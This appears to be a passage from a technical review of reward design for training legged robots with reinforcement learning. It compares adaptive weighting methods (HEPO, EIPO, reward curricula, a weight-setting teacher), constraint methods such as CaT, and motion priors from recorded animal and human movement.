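A weight that suits a skilled robot can also be wrong for one that is still learning. At λ = 0.2, running earns 0.8 per step and standing earns 0. But a learning robot that stumbles at 0.2 m/s, using as much energy as a good walker, earns −0.2, so the easiest way for it to increase its reward is to stop moving.

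Most designers find the weights by trial and error. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* estimates that tuning the reward for ANYmal's walking policies takes about two days for someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because safety concerns such as hard impacts were difficult to express in the reward. Several newer methods instead adjust the balance during training.

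### Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, proposed Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization, or HEPO. "Heuristic reward" is their name for the auxiliary reward. HEPO trains two policies together. One of them, π_H, maximizes H alone. The other, π, is the policy the designer will use, and it maximizes J + H under the condition

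J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

In other words, π must do the task at least as well as a policy trained without the task reward. This standard is sensible only if the robot can learn something about the task from H alone. It can in the benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used, because H is the complete hand-made reward that came with each task. For the simulated Ant, H includes progress towards the target, posture bonuses and effort penalties, while J includes only progress.

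One round of training goes like this:

1. Each policy controls the simulated robots for half of the round's data, so the total is the same as in an ordinary PPO run.
2. Critics estimate the advantage of every action twice, once for the task reward and once for the heuristic reward.
3. PPO updates π_H to increase H, and updates π to increase (1 + α)J + H. Both updates use all the data. To correct for actions that the other policy chose, the algorithm weights each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies.
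4. The algorithm estimates how far π is ahead of π_H on the task and updates the multiplier α:

α ← max(0, α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)]),

where η is a small step size.

The multiplier α starts at 0. It rises when π does worse than π_H, which gives the task reward more weight in the next round, and shrinks back towards 0 when π does better. Because the estimates are noisy, the algorithm uses the median of the last eight. It can correct a shortfall only after it occurs, so π may be worse than π_H for a while. Lee and colleagues have no proof that π converges to the best policy for the task.

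#### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Lee and colleagues compared HEPO with other methods on 29 tasks, with five training seeds each. Only three tasks involve walking (ANYmal, Ant and Humanoid), while two involve flying and 24 involve robot arms and hands. None is a navigation task with obstacles.

Averaged over the tasks, a randomly chosen HEPO run has a 62% probability of achieving a higher task return than a randomly chosen run trained on H alone. The confidence interval lies above 50%, so the advantage is probably real, but it is modest. The average is also weak evidence about legged robots because it includes 26 tasks that don't involve walking.

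The rewards in these benchmarks were already well tuned, so H alone is hard to beat. Compared with H alone, training on J alone generally did worse, and training on a fixed sum J + λH did slightly worse. Lee and colleagues had set λ = 1 for the fixed sum because that value worked best on three of the tasks. When they varied λ on those tasks, the results of the fixed sum changed a lot, while HEPO did well over a wide range of values.

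#### Twelve rewards written by students

HEPO's advantage was larger with rewards that had been tuned only briefly. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to each write a reward for training a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet. Each student trained a policy, watched videos of the result and revised the reward. Half of them used HEPO and half used ordinary PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

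The task return is scaled so that ordinary PPO trained with the benchmark's original reward scores 1. The interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs) was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO trained on the students' rewards alone. HEPO did significantly better on nine of the twelve rewards.

Designers of walking rewards would recognize some of the students' mistakes. One student gave the penalty on large actions a weight of 1 instead of the original 7.5. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's results had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's, so a better reward still gave a better policy.

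The arm's task reward is 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, an unusually clear measure. A walking robot has no equivalent moment of success, so it is uncertain whether HEPO would compensate for a badly written walking reward as well.

### Why shaping with a guarantee did worse

Potential-based shaping guarantees policy invariance, which means that adding the shaping term does not change which policy is best for the task. HEPO aims for policy improvement, which means that the trained policy should do the task better than some reference policy. A method can have either property without the other. Invariance is of little use if PPO never gets near the best policy, and a policy can improve on its reference while remaining far from the best.

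In the 29-task comparison, potential-based shaping did no better than training on J alone and worse than training on H, which has no invariance guarantee. With the students' rewards, shaping had an interquartile mean of 0.00. Lee and colleagues conclude from the benchmark result that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice". This is too strong, because the theorem can hold even when shaping doesn't improve performance.

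Part of the explanation is how PPO uses rewards. To estimate advantages, it compares each reward with the change in the critic's prediction V from one state to the next. With shaping, this comparison becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)].

Adding the shaping term to the reward thus has the same effect as adding Φ to the critic's predictions. The critic starts out more accurate if Φ is a good estimate of the future task reward, and less accurate if Φ is a bad one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the advantage estimator that Lee and colleagues used, shows that the estimator can itself be interpreted as shaping, with the critic as the potential. PPO with this estimator therefore already provides some of the benefit a designer hopes to get from a hand-made potential.

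The choice of potential made matters worse. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself, so the robot received γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ at each step, where hₜ is the heuristic reward at step t. A good potential predicts the total task reward still to come, but h measures only how well one step went. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks well and earns a steady h of 1 receives only 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step from this shaping term, so almost all the guidance that made H useful is lost.

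Another problem is that the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, whereas h also depends on the action, for example through torque penalties. If the robot takes action a in state s, the shaping terms from that step on add up to −h(s, a). An action that incurs a penalty of 0.5 then looks 0.5 better than it should, so the shaping favours the large actions that the penalty was supposed to discourage.

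This comparison therefore tested a poor potential. We can still fairly conclude that a guarantee doesn't help a designer who has only an ordinary walking reward and no good guess at future returns. Jeon and colleagues got small but real benefits from potentials they wrote for the posture of their running humanoid.

### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

HEPO's predecessor, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), compares the policy with a different reference. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) introduced EIPO in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* to deal with exploration bonuses, which are auxiliary rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses help when the task reward is hard to find, but they can also distract the agent.

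In a small navigation test, the agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal at the top of a map. In a corridor at the bottom, dots appeared in new random places in every episode, so the corridor never stopped being novel. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and a novelty bonus explored the corridor and did worse than one trained on the task reward alone. EIPO did better than both across five seeds. Its multiplier fell at first, which favoured exploration, and rose after the agent had found the goal.

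EIPO requires the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task. That policy is unknown, so the algorithm trains a second policy, π_J, on the task reward alone and uses it as a stand-in. On 61 Atari video games, a run with EIPO had a 65% chance of beating a run trained on the task reward alone, compared with 49% for a run trained on a fixed sum of the task reward and the exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues found less consistent gains with another kind of bonus.

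The running robot from the start of this section shows why the reference matters. Its auxiliary reward is a pure energy penalty, so a policy trained on H alone stands still and has a task return of 0. Under HEPO, π could also stand still and satisfy the condition, so α would never rise. Under EIPO, π_J learns to run, so if π stands still, its task return is lower than π_J's and α rises. The best policy for (1 + α)J + H changes from standing to walking when α passes 1, and to running when α passes 3.

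EIPO has the opposite weakness when the task reward is rarely given, because π_J then learns little and is easy to match. Lee and colleagues tried π_J as the reference in HEPO on three tasks, including Ant, and the results were notably worse, sometimes even below those of H alone.

#### A real quadruped

Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, applied EIPO to the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped. In their main test, the robot had to run straight ahead as fast as possible, with an energy penalty as the auxiliary term. They compared EIPO with ordinary PPO at nine values of λ, with three seeds each.

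| Training method | Peak speed in simulation (m/s) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| PPO, no energy penalty | 2.12 |
| PPO, λ = 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| PPO, λ = 0.001 | 1.64 |
| PPO, λ = 0.01 | 1.45 |
| PPO, λ = 0.02 | 1.37 |

Even the smallest penalty made the policy trained with PPO about a quarter slower. Yet the policy trained with EIPO, which also used the penalty, was faster than the one trained with PPO without it. The task reward was almost the same as speed, so PPO without the penalty must have stopped at a poor local optimum. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that EIPO avoided that optimum by changing the weight of the penalty during training, but they did not test this separately.

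Although the energy penalty can hurt PPO, it helped on ground with bumps of up to 15 cm, where PPO did badly without it. EIPO matched or beat PPO there at every commanded speed, with a clear advantage from 0.4 m/s upwards.

On the physical robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the run ended, while the PPO policy reached about 1.5 m/s. The comparison somewhat favors EIPO, because the PPO policy was the one trained with λ = 0.01. The faster PPO policies, trained without an energy penalty, behaved so badly in simulation that Mahankali and colleagues considered them unsafe to run on hardware.

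They also trained EIPO policies to follow forward, sideways and turning commands, using a reward with only tracking and energy terms. These policies did about as well as PPO with a standard reward of many terms, though they were better at high forward speeds and worse at high turning rates. On the real robot, one of them walked at low speeds and galloped at its top speed, although no term in the reward described a gait.

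EIPO still required some tuning. Mahankali and colleagues started λ at 0.005 for flat ground but 0.0002 for rough ground and top speed. The energy term also needed a survival bonus to keep the robot from ending episodes early.

### Task first, behaviour afterwards

A simpler approach is to leave the auxiliary terms out until the robot can do the task. Researchers had done this for ANYmal and the Solo12 by raising the penalties gradually. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied a version with two stages and an automatic switch. Their reward is

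(1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour,

where r_task includes any terms that help the robot learn the task, and r_behaviour covers matters of style such as smoothness and effort.

Training begins with w = 0. The algorithm fits a line to the recent task reward and switches to the second stage when the line is nearly flat. To avoid switching before learning has started, it also requires the task reward to be at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. Then w rises steadily to its target value over 200,000 steps.

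The method stores the two parts of the reward separately, so when w changes, the algorithm can recompute the reward for old data and keep learning from it. This works with SAC and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old data, but not with ordinary PPO, which discards its data after every round.

Freitag and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with three seeds. In one test, a wheeled robot drove to a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, with behaviour terms for holding a set speed, accelerating gently and staying near a planned path. Its success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over both algorithms and three target values of w. In one of the walking tasks, the average reward of a two-legged runner rose from 0.47 to 0.62 with TD3 and from 0.45 to 0.57 with SAC. The same robot walking at a lower speed hardly improved, probably because the behaviour terms had not been interfering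 with the task.

#### Where it failed

On four tasks with a robot arm, the curriculum raised success from 62.1% to 97.6% at w = 0.25. At w = 0.75, success was near 0% with or without it. On one task, in which a simulated finger turns an object, the curriculum lowered the average reward with both algorithms. Switching after a fixed 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching later, but better results than no curriculum. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of autonomous trucks that found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective.

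The curriculum can't repair a full reward that favours the wrong behaviour, because the robot trains on that reward after the switch. The wheeled robot receives 10 for reaching the goal. At w = 0.5, driving smoothly at the set speed near the planned path earns at least 0.5 per step, so 20 such steps earn at least as much as arriving. An episode can last 300 steps, so, ignoring discounting, a robot with room to circle in front of the goal would earn more by circling until time runs out.

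The success rate probably rose because the policies kept heading for the goal as they had learned to in the first stage, when the reward depended almost entirely on arriving. Consistent with this, the curriculum with TD3 succeeded at least as often as the baseline but earned slightly less of the full reward, and Freitag and colleagues report that the baseline tended towards somewhat longer episodes. When they included the goal bonus in the curriculum, so that it shrank to 5 in the second stage, SAC learned to collect behaviour rewards instead of doing the task.

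*SHOES* (2026), which adapts a legged robot's walking policy to changed hardware, uses the opposite order. The first stage trains a policy with tracking, posture and gait terms. The second stage freezes that network, trains an addition to it and sets all of the first stage's shaping terms to zero. The robot no longer needs those terms because the frozen network already produces a reasonable gait. When they were left in, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking very cautiously. A robot that starts from nothing may still need to learn the task before it can learn style.

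### A teacher that adjusts the weights

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second learning program, the teacher, to set the auxiliary weights. The teacher receives the recent history of the weights, the task reward and each auxiliary reward, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary term. The robot then trains with those weights for a while. The teacher's reward is the robot's task reward, so it learns to choose weights that help the robot succeed. Both programs learn with PPO.

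In a simulated navigation task with narrow corridors, the robot earned a reward of 20 for reaching its target. The auxiliary terms covered collisions, progress and keeping a safe distance from obstacles. The teacher's weights gave a success rate of 82.67%, compared with 80.32% for fixed weights chosen by experts. The standard deviations are about 2 points each, so the difference may be due to chance. Training with the teacher's weights still reached 80% success about 35% sooner.

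The gain was much larger for an off-road vehicle on steep, rocky ground, where success rose from 34.44% to 76.67%. Weights that changed at random gave 12.22%, so variation alone didn't explain the gain. On a one-tenth-scale physical vehicle, the policy trained with the teacher crossed a rock course in 5 of 5 trials, while the policy trained with the expert's weights crossed it in 2 of 5. With so few trials, a difference this large could still arise by chance about one time in six.

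At the end of training on the off-road task, the vehicle was still optimizing a mixture of the task and four auxiliary terms, although the method's name suggests that these terms are eventually removed. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weight on the penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 before falling to 0.42. The weights on speed and on avoiding stalls both rose to 0.65.

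Unlike HEPO and EIPO, the teacher doesn't compare the robot with a reference policy, so nothing prevents it from choosing weights worse than the expert's. But it can weight each term separately, while HEPO and EIPO change only the balance between the task and the auxiliary terms as a group.

### When the task measure is wrong

All these methods assume that J measures what the designer wants. HEPO, EIPO and the teacher increase the influence of J when the robot does badly on it, and the two-stage curriculum trains on the task terms first. If J has a flaw that the auxiliary terms might have corrected, these methods make the correction less likely by weakening or delaying those terms.

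In the ANYmal task from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the task reward is minus the squared error in speed and turning rate, so it is never positive, and the episode ends when the robot's body or knees touch the ground. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is always 0.5 m/s off its commanded speed has a return of −25. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s, and falls after 20 time steps, has a return of about −18. A quick fall therefore has a higher return than a clumsy walk. Good walking still has the highest return, since a robot that is only 0.1 m/s off gets −1.

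The heuristic reward for the same robot doesn't have this flaw, because it replaces negative totals with zero. Early in training, when both policies walk badly, π could score higher than π_H on J by falling sooner. The flaw should matter less once π_H walks well.

Mahankali and colleagues encountered a different problem. PPO trained on speed alone produced faster policies than PPO with an energy penalty, and these policies scored better on the measure J, but they were unsafe. Although the energy penalty was officially a secondary concern, it had contributed to the behavior the designers wanted.

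Many auxiliary terms for walking robots have this double role. A smoothness penalty makes the gait look better, but it also discourages a simulated robot from gliding along on vibrating feet, as the Ant did. If J is forward progress in the simulator, the vibrating gait scores well on J. Once the smoothness penalty makes π slower than its reference, HEPO or EIPO would raise the weight of J and weaken the protection against that gait. Similarly, a penalty for touching walls would look harmful if it were judged by success rate in a simulator where robots can slide along them. The teacher in *Reward Training Wheels* can make the same error. If a collision doesn't end the episode, a robot that scrapes along every wall still earns its 20 for arriving, and the teacher isn't rewarded for keeping the collision penalty high.

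Deciding which terms belong in J is therefore part of designing the reward. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that should walk fast, where a term for human-like movement might prevent it from finding a faster gait. If only speed matters, that is a reason to let J override the term. If the robot will work among people, how it walks may also belong in J. If a requirement must hold however much it slows the robot, such as a limit on torque or contact, a designer can remove it from the sum and impose it as a constraint.

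## Hard limits and recorded motion in place of penalties

With a penalty on energy, a policy will use more energy whenever the extra task reward exceeds the extra penalty. A constraint rules out energy use above a set limit, however much reward it would bring.

The invented robot from the previous section uses 2 units of energy per step when it walks at 1 m/s and 6 when it runs at 2 m/s. With a limit of 3 units per step, walking is the best policy even if the designer doubles the reward for speed. If the designer instead used a penalty with weight λ = 0.3, doubling that reward would make running best. To set the limit, the designer has to know what the motors can withstand, which the manufacturer can usually say, whereas setting the penalty requires knowing how much energy a metre per second is worth.

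A limit can apply to every step or to an average. A robot that runs a quarter of the time and walks the rest averages exactly 3 units, so it meets an average limit of 3 while going faster than a robot that only walks. An average limit is therefore enough to protect a battery but not a gearbox, which can break in a single step.

HEPO and EIPO constrain the task return. The methods below constrain physical quantities such as torque, joint speed and foot slip.

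### A price that rises near the limit

The standard formulation gives each constraint k a cost, whose expected discounted sum under policy π is Cₖ(π). The policy should maximize its return J(π) while keeping every Cₖ(π) at or below a limit dₖ. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used this formulation to train seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas. Their reward has only three terms, which cover following the command, low torque and smooth actions. They expressed the other requirements as eleven constraints. Some limit how often an undesirable event occurs, such as a joint exceeding its rated speed. Others limit the average of a quantity, such as how fast the feet slide while on the ground.

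The algorithm maximizes

J(π) + (1/t) Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)),

where t sets how steep the second part is. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit. In effect, the constraint is a price that doubles each time the remaining margin halves, and that is close to zero when the policy is far from the limit.

An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, and the logarithm is undefined for any limit that is broken. At each update, the algorithm therefore replaces each broken limit with a temporary one slightly above the policy's current cost. As the policy improves, the temporary limit comes down until it reaches the real one.

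Kim and colleagues ran the policies on two physical quadrupeds and checked the limits on one of them, Raibo, with about 25 minutes of outdoor data. Joint angles were out of range in 0.7% of readings, joint speeds in 0.1% and torques in 0.2%. The constraints allowed 2.5% for each. Because these figures are averages over twelve joints, a single joint could exceed its limit 30% of the time without breaking the constraint.

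#### Limits compared with weights

Kim and colleagues also compared how much work it takes to tune penalties and to set limits. They started with a robot that had learned to move forward at more than 1 m/s with little torque, but it scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and did not use the trot they wanted.

| | Reward for forward speed | Steps with body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Mismatch with a trot |
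|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| After nine rounds of adding penalties | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| After three rounds of adding constraints | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Most of the nine rounds went into finding weights. For example, a weight of 10,000 on foot slip cut the reward for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so the next round used 1,000. Someone with more experience of this robot might have made better first guesses and needed fewer rounds.

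Kim and colleagues' test on a second robot is more convincing. They applied a twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo to ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. The new policy followed commands poorly, and its legs strayed from their normal posture. The version with constraints transferred well. Only the reward weight on torque changed across all seven robots, although several limits, such as how high to lift the feet, changed with the robot's size.

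Constraints did not make Raibo better at following commands. Its tracking error was 0.36 with the twelve-term reward and 0.50 with constraints. The difference came from the shape of the tracking term. When both versions used the same bell curve, the constrained version's error fell to 0.37.

### Constraints as terminations

The logarithmic method needs a cost prediction for every constraint and a modified training algorithm. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a simpler method, whose name stands for "constraints as terminations". Designers already end an episode when the robot falls, which takes away all its later reward. CaT takes away part of the later reward when the robot breaks a limit, and it takes more for larger violations. At every step:

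1. The algorithm measures by how much each quantity exceeds its limit. This is the violation cᵢ, which is zero if the robot is within the limit.
2. It divides cᵢ by cᵢᵐᵃˣ, a running average of the largest violations in recent training data, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by pᵢ, the largest share of reward that the constraint can take away, and keeps the highest value over all constraints:

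   δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ/cᵢᵐᵃˣ).

4. It multiplies the reward for this step and all later steps by 1 − δ.

The simulated robot keeps walking, and only its reward shrinks. PPO needs a few changed lines and no extra critics.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, for a return of 100. One violation with δ = 0.25 lowers that return by 25. If the robot breaks a limit at every step with δ = 0.05, its return falls to 16. Doubling the reward doubles these losses, so a larger task reward can't outweigh the limit as it could a fixed penalty. Dividing by recent violations also makes the limit stricter over time, because a violation of a given size lowers the return more once the policy has stopped making larger ones.

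Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the Solo-12, a light quadruped that should not exert more than 3 newton-metres at any joint. They set p to 1 for knee or body collisions and hard footfalls, so a violation could take away all later reward. For everything else, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set p to 1 for all of the constraint terms, which numbered more than 60, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and then has no reward to learn from. On flat ground in simulation, the robot trained with CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an established method that adds a penalty once a limit is broken. It also earned more tracking reward, averaged over four training seeds.

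A few strict limits can still work. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode if the foot on the board moves by more than 5 cm, so the humanoid has to learn to plant that foot before it can collect much reward for riding. The paper did not test its termination conditions one at a time, so the effect of this one alone is unknown.

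Chane-Sane and colleagues compared three policies on the physical Solo-12, using an obstacle course with 40 attempts per obstacle. The first policy had the usual tracking reward. The second had a tracking constraint, which it violated if its speed differed from the command by more than 0.2 m/s. For the third, the style limits, such as keeping the body level, applied everywhere instead of only on flat ground.

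| | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a constraint | Style limits everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average time over the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

A robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform, so a style limit that keeps the body level on flat ground would prevent it from climbing. *LoComposition* (2026) trains quadrupeds without prescribing a gait and uses CaT's soft limits only for quantities with a direct physical or operational meaning.

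### Exploits that a limit does not stop

A robot that stands still breaks no limit on torque, speed or contact. The policy with tracking as a reward often stood still when commanded to walk sideways over the stairs, which explains much of its low score there. Under the standard tracking term, a robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.3 m/s still earns 0.70 per step, while one that walks can lose all its later reward if a knee hits a stair. Standing still may therefore have been the better policy under the objective as written. Making tracking a constraint made standing still a violation and doubled the success rate, but the robot then spent more time over its torque limit.

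A limit also permits everything below it. A tolerance of 0.2 m/s would let a robot that should be standing drift 12 metres in a minute, which is one reason to have a separate constraint for standing, as Chane-Sane and colleagues do. Bora's humanoid held its waist at 45°, and with a tighter limit of 10° it would probably have held it at 10°. Limits can also allow vibration. The Solo-12's joint acceleration limit of 800 rad/s² lets a joint swing almost 2° to each side 25 times a second.

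Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a loose limit on the Unitree G1 humanoid in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. They first trained it with CaT and gave every joint the limits that suit the legs, including 600 rad/s² for acceleration. Their own method sets tighter limits for the arms, including 20 rad/s² for acceleration, and starts reducing the reward at 70% of a limit. In simulation, the tighter limits alone cut the average rate of change of the arm commands from 1.63 to 0.83 rad/s, and reducing the reward before the limit was reached cut it further to 0.65 rad/s.

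Ordinary smoothness penalties did about as well as CaT for the arms and better for the legs, where they gave a third less joint acceleration. Panchal and colleagues chose their limits by measuring how an already trained policy moved, since no data sheet specifies how smoothly an arm should move. Setting a limit for this kind of requirement takes trial and error, just as setting a penalty weight does.

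Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that CaT also doesn't guarantee soft limits, which they describe as "strong behavioural preferences". They used CaT to train a simulated quadruped with an arm under lunar gravity. The robot spent up to ten times less time over its soft limits than an unconstrained one and broke no hard limit. But in the example with a return of 100, a robot that breaks a limit at every step with δ = 0.001 loses only about 9% of its return, so it would still gain from a violation that raised its reward by more than 10%.

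Because CaT counts only the worst violation, a robot that is already breaking one limit can break others less severely without losing more reward. CaT also scales down any penalties left in the reward. With δ = 0.25, an effort penalty of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3 just when the robot exceeds its torque limit. If the total reward is negative, a robot can gain by breaking a hard limit, just as it can gain by falling on purpose. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrite every penalty as a positive reward that shrinks as the behaviour gets worse.

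Kim and colleagues' method and CaT apply their limits only during training. The finished policy is an ordinary network that sends commands without checking the torque. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a method that lets engineers set different constraints for training and deployment.

### Learning style from recorded motion

Limits work best for requirements that a designer can express as a number. Natural movement is harder to express this way, so some designers replace style penalties with recordings of an animal or a person. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines the two approaches by using CaT with recorded motion.

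The simplest way to use a recording is to reward the robot for matching it moment by moment. This becomes awkward when the robot has to move at a speed that isn't in the recording. Adversarial motion priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced for animated characters in 2021, compare the general style of movement instead. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the method to a physical robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*.

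AMP trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives two consecutive states, either from the recordings or from the simulated robot. It learns to output D = 1 for recorded motion and D = −1 for the robot's. The robot's style reward is

max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4),

which is 1 if the discriminator takes the movement for a recording and 0 if it is sure that the movement came from the robot. The discriminator keeps training on the robot's latest movements, so the policy has to keep improving to fool it. If the robot moved exactly like the recordings, the discriminator could do no better than output 0, and the style reward would be 0.75.

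Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They converted the motion to the proportions of the A1, a small quadruped, and gave the style reward a weight of 0.65 and the tracking reward 0.35. For comparison, they trained one policy with thirteen hand-written style terms and another with the tracking reward alone. The table shows the simulated cost of transport, which is the power used divided by the robot's weight times its speed.

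| Commanded speed (m/s) | AMP | Hand-written style terms | Tracking reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy rewarded only for tracking commands kept its average speed within 5% of every command, but it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which Escontrela and colleagues considered too dangerous for the real robot. The AMP policy used 21 to 32% less energy than the policy trained with hand-written reward terms. On the physical robot, the AMP policy changed from a pace to a canter when the command rose from 1 to 2 m/s, although no reward term described either gait.

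These results compare AMP with a single hand-written reward, and a better-tuned reward might narrow the gap. AMP's policy was also 4 to 10% slower than commanded at every speed. The style reward is one part of a weighted sum, so a policy can give up some tracking accuracy for better style, as it can with a penalty. The discriminator is also a proxy, and its inputs include positions and velocities but not forces, so it can't detect a robot that wastes energy by pushing its feet against each other while it moves normally.

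In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AMP with recordings of people to train a physical humanoid with twelve leg joints. It learned to walk, goose-step and climb stairs, with estimated success rates of 95%, 97% and 85%. Alongside AMP, the reward still included penalties on abrupt actions and torque, and a bonus for following a simple rhythmic pattern of leg movements.

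### Recordings the robot cannot follow

A robot can't learn a movement that would make it fall over. Bora wrote a leg-lift movement for the simulated humanoid by hand and checked that every joint stayed within its range. But in the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot. The robot has a mass of 69 kg, so gravity would tip it with a torque of about 143 newton-metres. The ankle can't counter this torque, because the foot only rests on the floor and would roll over its edge.

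Bora's seven changes to the training setup could not have solved this problem. A policy that avoids falling is limited to movements the robot can perform, and the reward only determines which of them counts as closest to the example. Since the reward compares joint angles, the closest movement may keep both feet on the ground. A new reward term can change which movement that is, but the robot must still be able to perform it.

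Before any training, Bora recommends checking that the centre of mass in every one-legged pose lies above the area that the supporting foot covers. If it doesn't, the designer should change the pose. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, and tilting the ankle back by the same angle to keep the sole flat, moved the centre of mass by 0.0095 m per degree. Correcting the full 0.21 m error would have taken about 22°. Bora used 20°, within the joint's limit of 27°, which left the centre of mass only 0.02 m off.

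This check suits slow movements and poses that the robot has to hold. When a robot runs, its centre of mass can pass well outside its supporting foot, because the next step stops the robot from falling. So Bora also plays the corrected movement on the simulated robot without a policy, to see whether the correct foot leaves the ground at the right time.

Even with the corrected example, a policy that had to discover the sideways tilt from the reward held the joint at 1 to 3° instead of 20°. The solution was to send the example's joint angles straight to the motors and let the policy add corrections. The example alone then kept the foot off the ground for the whole movement. Like Bora's other results, this comes from one training seed in simulation.

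Recordings of people are usually safer than hand-written movements, since a person has performed them, but editing can make them physically impossible too. Green and colleagues describe earlier work on Cassie that stretched and compressed a single walking movement to cover other speeds. Some of the resulting movements were physically impossible, and they warn that rewarding a robot for following such movements may conflict with its dynamics and harm learning. They instead used a simplified model, a mass on springy legs, to compute a separate movement for every 0.1 m/s from 0 to 2 m/s.

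### Gaits better than the recorded one

Even a recording that the robot can follow may not show the best way for it to move. A dog's gait evolved for a dog's muscles and tendons, while the A1 has electric motors and a stiff back. If most of the reward depends on moving like a dog, training does little to favor a gait that suits the robot better.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues left AMP out when they trained their humanoid to run and jump. They argue that it would discourage the large, explosive movements these gaits need, and that a runner trained with it would probably settle into a fast walk. But they give no results for running or jumping with AMP. They compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it, which doesn't isolate AMP's effect. Even without AMP, their runner had to follow a rhythmic pattern of leg movements, which limited the gaits it could learn.

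Green and colleagues accept that rewarding a robot for following an example severely restricts what it can learn, which is unacceptable for some tasks. They consider the restriction an advantage for walking on two legs, because a policy that must stay close to a normal gait has less room for strange movements that exploit the reward or the simulator. Finding a slightly better gait is worth little if the search also produces gaits like vibrating feet.

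The argument is weaker when performance matters more than appearance. The Tien Kung Omni won its 400-metre race after abandoning the planned human arm swing. A style reward learned from human sprinters would have pushed it back towards that swing.

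## Choosing the tasks a robot trains on

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change the commands, terrain and goals that the robot meets in training. The argument for this approach runs as follows:

1. An exploit earns a high reward on some tasks and a low reward on others.
2. If training includes enough tasks on which the exploit earns little, some other behaviour earns more on average.
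3. Training increases the average reward, so the policy gives up the exploit.

A robot told to walk can collect reward by standing still. Under the usual tracking term, standing still earns 0.70 per step when the commanded speed is 0.3 m/s and 0.02 when it is 1 m/s. Suppose that walking as commanded earns 0.6 per step at either speed, after effort penalties. If the robot trains only at 0.3 m/s, standing still earns more than walking. If half its commands are 0.3 m/s and half are 1 m/s, standing still averages only 0.36, so walking earns more.

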